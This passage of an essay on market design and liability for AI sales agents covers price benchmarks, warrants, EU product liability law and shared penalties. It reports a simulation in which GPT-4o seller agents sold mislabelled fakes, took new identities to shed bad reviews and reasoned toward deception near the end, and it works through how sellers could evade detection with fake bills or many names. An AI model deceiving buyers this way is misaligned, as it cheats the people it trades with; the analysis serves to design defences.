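A café benefits from a pool whether or not it contributes, so it may leave the work to others. Boston gives each employer that contributes a private ranking against the rest, but this may not be enough. According to Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*, more than 200 employers joined the agreement, about twice as many as contributed in 2025, though some may have had other reasons for not taking part. A pool for AI agents could answer queries only from contributors, and uploading each order automatically would take them almost no effort. Automatic uploading would also reduce reporting bias, since buyers would no longer choose which dealings to submit.

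Sellers could also submit fake bills. Suppose a week's pool has 400 genuine bills with an average of $100 and the usual standard deviation of $8. A roaster that charges $102.50 can raise the average to its own price by adding ten fake bills of $202.50 each. The same ten would raise the median, the middle bill, by only about 25 cents. Raising the median by $2.50 would take nearly 100 fakes. Encryption makes fakes harder to catch, because nobody can look at a suspicious entry.

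The pool could accept only transactions that the marketplace can verify. To fake a sale, the roaster would then have to buy from itself and pay the marketplace's commission. At 3%, a hundred sham sales of $110 would cost $330. A roaster that skims $2.50 from each of 400 cafés makes $1,000 a week, so it might still find the sham sales worthwhile. Limiting any one buyer's influence on the benchmark would help, but only if the roaster can't easily create more buyers.

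An exploiter can also spread its sales over many names. With 1,584 dealings under one name, a test has an 80% chance of catching a $0.50 skim. If the roaster splits them equally among ten names, the chance falls to about 20% for each name. On average, the test will flag two of the ten, and the roaster can move their customers to the other eight.

To prevent this, whoever runs the pool could group sellers by bank account or ask model vendors whether several sales agents share a vendor account. But an operator could open several bank or vendor accounts. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that controls on AI agents depend on.

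### When published prices help sellers

A pool can also harm the buyers it is meant to protect. Danish concrete makers used to publish similar list prices but give customers secret discounts averaging 25% to 31%. In October 1993 the country's competition authority decided to publish what buyers really paid, hoping they would shop around. It collected invoices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants. Usually about three months later, it published each plant's list price, the average price customers had paid, and the average price of the five cheapest sales.

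Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1% to 2%. At four plants around Aarhus, prices had varied by up to 30% around their average. They ended up within 2% to 4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

Secret discounts win customers only until rivals find out and match them. Albaek and colleagues argue that the published figures let firms detect each other's discounts, which gave them less reason to offer any. Other explanations fit less well. Construction was recovering, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell.

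The evidence is inconclusive, because Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. The authority stopped publishing in 1996 after concluding that actual prices had risen towards list prices. AI sales agents could react much faster than Danish concrete makers, since they could check a public pool every minute and match a discount immediately.

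Each way of making a pool safer also makes exploitation harder to detect:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rivals responding quickly to a discount | Exploiters keep skimming in the meantime |
| Aggregation | Rivals seeing who gave a discount | Buyers can't see who overcharged |
| Verified transactions | Free invention of bills | The pool misses deals paid for elsewhere and offers that buyers refused |

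A three-month delay would let a roaster that skims 50 cents a week from each of 400 cafés take another $2,600. The delay might not prevent collusion either, since the Danish figures were already about three months old when firms saw them.

Publishing only a regional average would hide individual discounts better. But the café would have only its own bills to compare with that average, so detecting a 50-cent skim would again take 30 years. Averages can also hide unusual dealings. Since December 2024, Uber has shown drivers its average share for the week, but that average doesn't reveal the trips on which it keeps half the fare.

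Alternatively, the pool's keeper could hold each seller's records privately, test them, and tell buyers only whether a seller has failed. The judge in the law merchant model likewise disclosed only whether a trader had an unpaid judgment. Rivals would not see each other's prices, and the keeper could still test pairs of bidders for coordination. But buyers would have to trust that the keeper had not taken money to hide a failure. A seller that wanted to contest a failure would also need to see the evidence, which includes its rivals' prices.

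## What can be done when blame cannot be proved?

A café that can't prove its roaster cheated may still have some protection if the rules require less proof. A marketplace can make sellers stake money on their claims before a sale. A court can make a seller hand over its records once a complaint looks plausible. Lawmakers can also divide a loss among everyone who might have caused it.

### Staking money on a claim

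A warrant is money that a seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if someone shows the claim to be false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, where ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers traded for ten rounds.

Sellers could make high-quality products for $4 or low-quality ones for $2, and could label either kind as high quality. The platform set the price at $8 for products labeled high quality and $3 for all others. Buyers valued high-quality products at $12 and low-quality ones at $4, but learned the true quality only after paying. They then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which other buyers could see. In some markets, sellers could also stake $8 on a high-quality label. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the label and would receive the stake if the product was low quality.

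An honest sale of a high-quality product earns the seller $8 − $4 = $4. A fake earns $8 − $2 = $6. If the seller staked money on the fake and the buyer challenges it, the seller ends up with

$8 − $2 − $8 = −$2.

The buyer would have lost $4 on the fake, but with the stake it comes out $3 ahead. Buyers don't need to challenge every fake. If they challenge each one with probability *p*, a seller earns 6 − 8*p* on average from a warranted fake, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* is above a quarter.

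Sellers recognised that ratings alone left them plenty of opportunities to cheat. Each round, Lei and colleagues asked every seller how it would act in hypothetical situations. Every seller would sell low quality in a final round, after which its reputation would no longer matter. In 63% of answers, sellers would take a new identity if they had many bad reviews, and in 43% they would sell low quality at the start, before buyers could see any history.

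Their actual conduct was broadly similar. Sellers made about 48 low-quality products in the first round and 10 to 13 in each later round, though they labelled some of these honestly. They reset their identities about 11 times per market, and their written reasoning turned more to deception in the last three rounds. Fakes made up 26% of listings in one set of ratings-only markets. In the set that Lei and colleagues compared with warrants, the share was 13%:

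| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Fakes among them | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Lei and colleagues then repeated the comparison after posting bad financial news in the sellers' chat:

| News | Fakes with ratings only | Fakes with warrants |
|---|---|---|
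| Platform fees have risen | 1.5% | 0% |
| Competitors have cut prices | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| A loan payment is due | 2.2% | 0.2% |

These markets had fewer fakes than those without bad news, but sellers could talk to each other only in the markets with news, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants had little effect in the price war because it reduced honest sellers' margins. But the platform fixed all prices, so the news didn't change how much sellers earned by being honest or by cheating. The weak result may also be due to chance, since there were only five runs and they differed widely.

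Buyers in the experiment had more money than there were goods to buy, so every product sold and a bad rating never lost a seller a customer. A purely selfish seller would therefore have faked everything. The sellers' restraint is better evidence of how GPT-4o, the model behind all the agents, responded to its instructions than of how well ratings discipline a market.

The warrants' success also needs explaining. Sellers earned $84 from the 14 remaining fakes, exactly $6 each, so either no seller lost a stake or the totals leave those losses out. A shrewder seller could have sold its fakes without a warrant, since buyers bought everything anyway. A model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might notice this. Lei and colleagues show that warrants still work against such sellers if buyers refuse to pay $8 for anything without one. They also cite an earlier experiment with human buyers,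 in which warrants reduced cheating by AI sellers.

### Which claims can carry a warrant

A warrant still works if the seller changes its name or leaves the market, because the marketplace already holds the money. The warrant also gives victims of small losses a reason to complain, since someone who would ignore a $7 charge might dispute it to win a $20 stake.

Warrants work well against hidden fees. A seller can stake money on a promise that the final bill will match the advertised price, and the bill shows whether the promise was kept. The seller of a used van can stake money on the gearbox lasting a year, so the buyer never has to prove what the seller knew. But the seller then also pays for failures caused by bad luck or careless driving, and will raise the van's price to cover them.

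Small overcharges are harder to deter because the café has only noisy bills to go on, whereas a challenge in TruthMarketTwin always revealed the truth. If the roaster forfeits its stake whenever a bill exceeds $113, an honest roaster would lose the stake 5% of the time and one skimming $2.50 would lose it about 9% of the time. Because skimming raises the risk by only four percentage points, the stake must be about $60 to deter it. An honest roaster would then lose, on average, about $3 of its $10 profit per order to bad luck.

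Judging 64 bills together is much cheaper for the honest roaster. With a 5% false accusation rate and 80% power, a stake of about $213 makes the $160 skim unprofitable, and false accusations cost an honest roaster only about 17 cents an order on average. But the marketplace has to hold the stake for more than a year. A roaster with 400 cafés would have about $85,000 tied up, which could keep small or new sellers out.

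Warrants don't work for credence goods. If the café never learns whether its espresso machine needed a new pump, it never challenges the repair firm, so the firm never risks losing its stake. The firm could instead stake money on the machine working, but like the liability rule in expert markets, that wouldn't limit the bill.

### Making the seller explain

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is the law mentioned earlier that makes software producers liable without proof of negligence. It also makes the rest of a victim's case easier to prove, and it applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026.

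Suppose a home coffee machine run by AI software overheats and burns someone's kitchen. The owner has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the court can help:

1. The owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as photographs and the machine's last error message.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as software logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
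3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the machine was defective. It does the same if the machine broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the fire if fires are typical of such defects.
5. If the owner still faces excessive difficulty, for instance because the software is too complex, showing that a defect or a causal link is likely can be enough.

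The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. A manufacturer with harmless logs has a reason to produce them, because withholding them would make it look guilty. This resembles Milgrom's argument about sellers who withhold information.

The directive also helps victims when the manufacturer is unknown. If the victim can't identify anyone in the EU who is liable, a distributor becomes liable unless it names such a party, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. A similar rule for AI agents would give marketplaces a reason to find out who operates each agent.

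### Why a skimmed price falls outside

None of this helps a café that paid 50 cents too much, because the directive compensates only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The café lost only money, and the directive's preamble, available on the legal site Lexaris, states that "pure economic loss" should not by itself trigger liability.

The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and it doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for business. It defines a defect as a lack of safety, and a sales agent can overcharge its customers without endangering them. So a shopper could seek compensation under the directive if a defective AI agent erased her family photographs, but not if it paid too much for her shoes. For the overpayment, she would have to rely on contract law or other national rules, which the directive leaves in place.

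Many countries were also slow to adopt the directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported, less than four months before the deadline, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, victims generally can't sue a manufacturer under the directive itself.

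Differences between national laws could affect how much victims must prove. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The law firm Covington (2025) adds that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, while Finland's covers only how a company presents existing evidence.

The European Parliament is divided over reviving the separate AI liability rules that the Commission withdrew. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

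Lawmakers could extend the directive's method to overcharging. In the earlier marketplace of 1,000 sellers, the café's test flagged 16 exploiters and 49 honest sellers. Punishing all 65 would be unjust, but requiring them to open their pricing records would let the honest ones clear themselves. At $200 per seller, disclosure would cost the honest sellers $9,800 in total. But an honest seller may be unable to explain why its AI agent chose a price, and a presumption of guilt would then punish it for using software it doesn't understand. The method also requires someone to suspect an overcharge first.

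### Dividing the bill by market share

Sometimes victims can prove the wrong but not who did it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman alleged that she had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, while pregnant. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't tell whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would owe a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

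Suppose three sellers supply identical defective seals for espresso machines, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. The seals ruin 100 machines worth $1,000 each, and nobody can tell which seller's seal ruined which machine. If the sellers split the damages by market share, they pay the café $500, $300 and $200 for each ruined machine. The largest seller pays $50,000 in total, which is about what its seals cost the cafés.

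This works only if every seller's seals are equally bad. Suppose the smallest seller fixes its seals and keeps its 20% of the market. The damage falls from $100,000 to $80,000, but the seller still owes 20% of it, or $16,000, for machines it did not ruin. It prevents $20,000 of damage but saves only $4,000, so it has the same weak incentive as a member of a team that splits everything equally.

The exception in *Sindell* reduces this problem, because a seller that can trace its seals can show which machines they never entered. New York's highest court removed that defence in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), holding each DES maker responsible for the risk it had created nationally, even if the maker could prove that a particular victim's mother had taken another company's pills. Several other states rejected market-share liability, and courts have rarely extended it to products that vary from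 maker to maker.

The rule could help when several AI agents use the same false sales pitch and buyers can't tell which one they dealt with. It is less suited to a suspected skim, because every company in the DES cases had sold the drug, whereas nine out of ten roasters may never have overcharged anyone.

### Charging everyone for the total

In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988), the economist Kathleen Segerson considered a regulator that can measure the pollution in a lake but can't trace it to particular farms. She proposed charging each farm for all the pollution above a target, rather than for a share of it.

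A marketplace could apply this to overcharging. Suppose ten roasters each fill 400 orders a week, and one of them overcharges by 50 cents an order, or $200 a week. The marketplace sees that total bills are $200 above the benchmark. If the ten roasters split that amount, the one that overcharged pays $20 and keeps $180. If each pays the full $200, it gains nothing. An operator that runs several roasters under different names would pay once for each name, so using false names would cost it more.

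If the charge deters everyone, nobody should have to pay it, but random variation in the bills can trigger it even when everyone is honest. With a standard deviation of $8 per bill, the total for 4,000 honest orders has a standard deviation of about $506. Segerson's scheme pays farms a subsidy when pollution is below the target, so chance gains and losses cancel out in the long run. Even with such a subsidy, a roaster that earns $4,000 a week would often gain or lose several hundred dollars by chance.

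Without the subsidy, honest roasters pay in about half of all weeks. The marketplace also has to charge $2 per dollar of excess to deter small skims, because an extra dollar of skimming raises the charge only in weeks when the total is already too high. An honest roaster then pays an average of about $404 a week, or 10% of its profit. If the fair price rises by 50 cents without the marketplace noticing, the benchmark is wrong, and even the charge of $1 per dollar costs every roaster about $2,000 a week.

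Laboratory experiments with people support the idea for groups. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (2002), John Spraggon found that charges that rose with total pollution brought groups close to the target, whereas a fixed fine did not. But some people polluted more than their share while others cut back to make up for it. In *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (2006), Vossler, Poe and colleagues let participants talk first, and groups offered a subsidy then cut pollution too far to collect it. Roasters could do the same by agreeing to charge less than the benchmark, because each dollar they gave up would earn each of the ten a dollar from the marketplace.

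Florida has used a milder version in the Everglades since the 1990s. Farms there earned credits against a land tax if the phosphorus leaving the whole farming area fell by more than a quarter. The area repeatedly beat that goal, but each farm also had to follow rules on its own practices, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the shared credit.

### When the innocent pay

These rules make honest sellers pay for other people's cheating or for bad luck. They can also damage the market by driving sellers out. A roaster that makes only $1 an order earns $400 a week, so it would have to leave if the charge averaged $404 a week.

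One reply is that innocent people pay either way. Without such a rule, the cafés bear the whole loss, and they can do little about a skim they can't see. Sellers, by contrast, can keep good records, report cheating rivals and avoid marketplaces that admit anyone. A charge that doesn't imply guilt also does less harm than a false accusation, which could make a roaster lose all 400 of its customers.

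This reply is stronger when sellers know how the others behave. Three firms in a small town may know which of them cheats, but ten sales agents that never deal with each other know no more about each other's prices than the cafés do. Helping them compare prices could lead them to coordinate, as happened in the Danish concrete market.

The marketplace is better placed to act, since it decides whom to admit and can see every bill. A regulator could charge it $200 for a $200 overcharge instead of charging ten roasters $200 each. The marketplace would have a reason to look for the culprit, because it would bear the full cost of the skimming it failed to stop. It would also have a reason to understate the overcharge, so someone else would have to measure it. Honest roasters and their customers would probably still pay through a higher commission, but $200 spread over 4,000 orders is only five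 cents per order.
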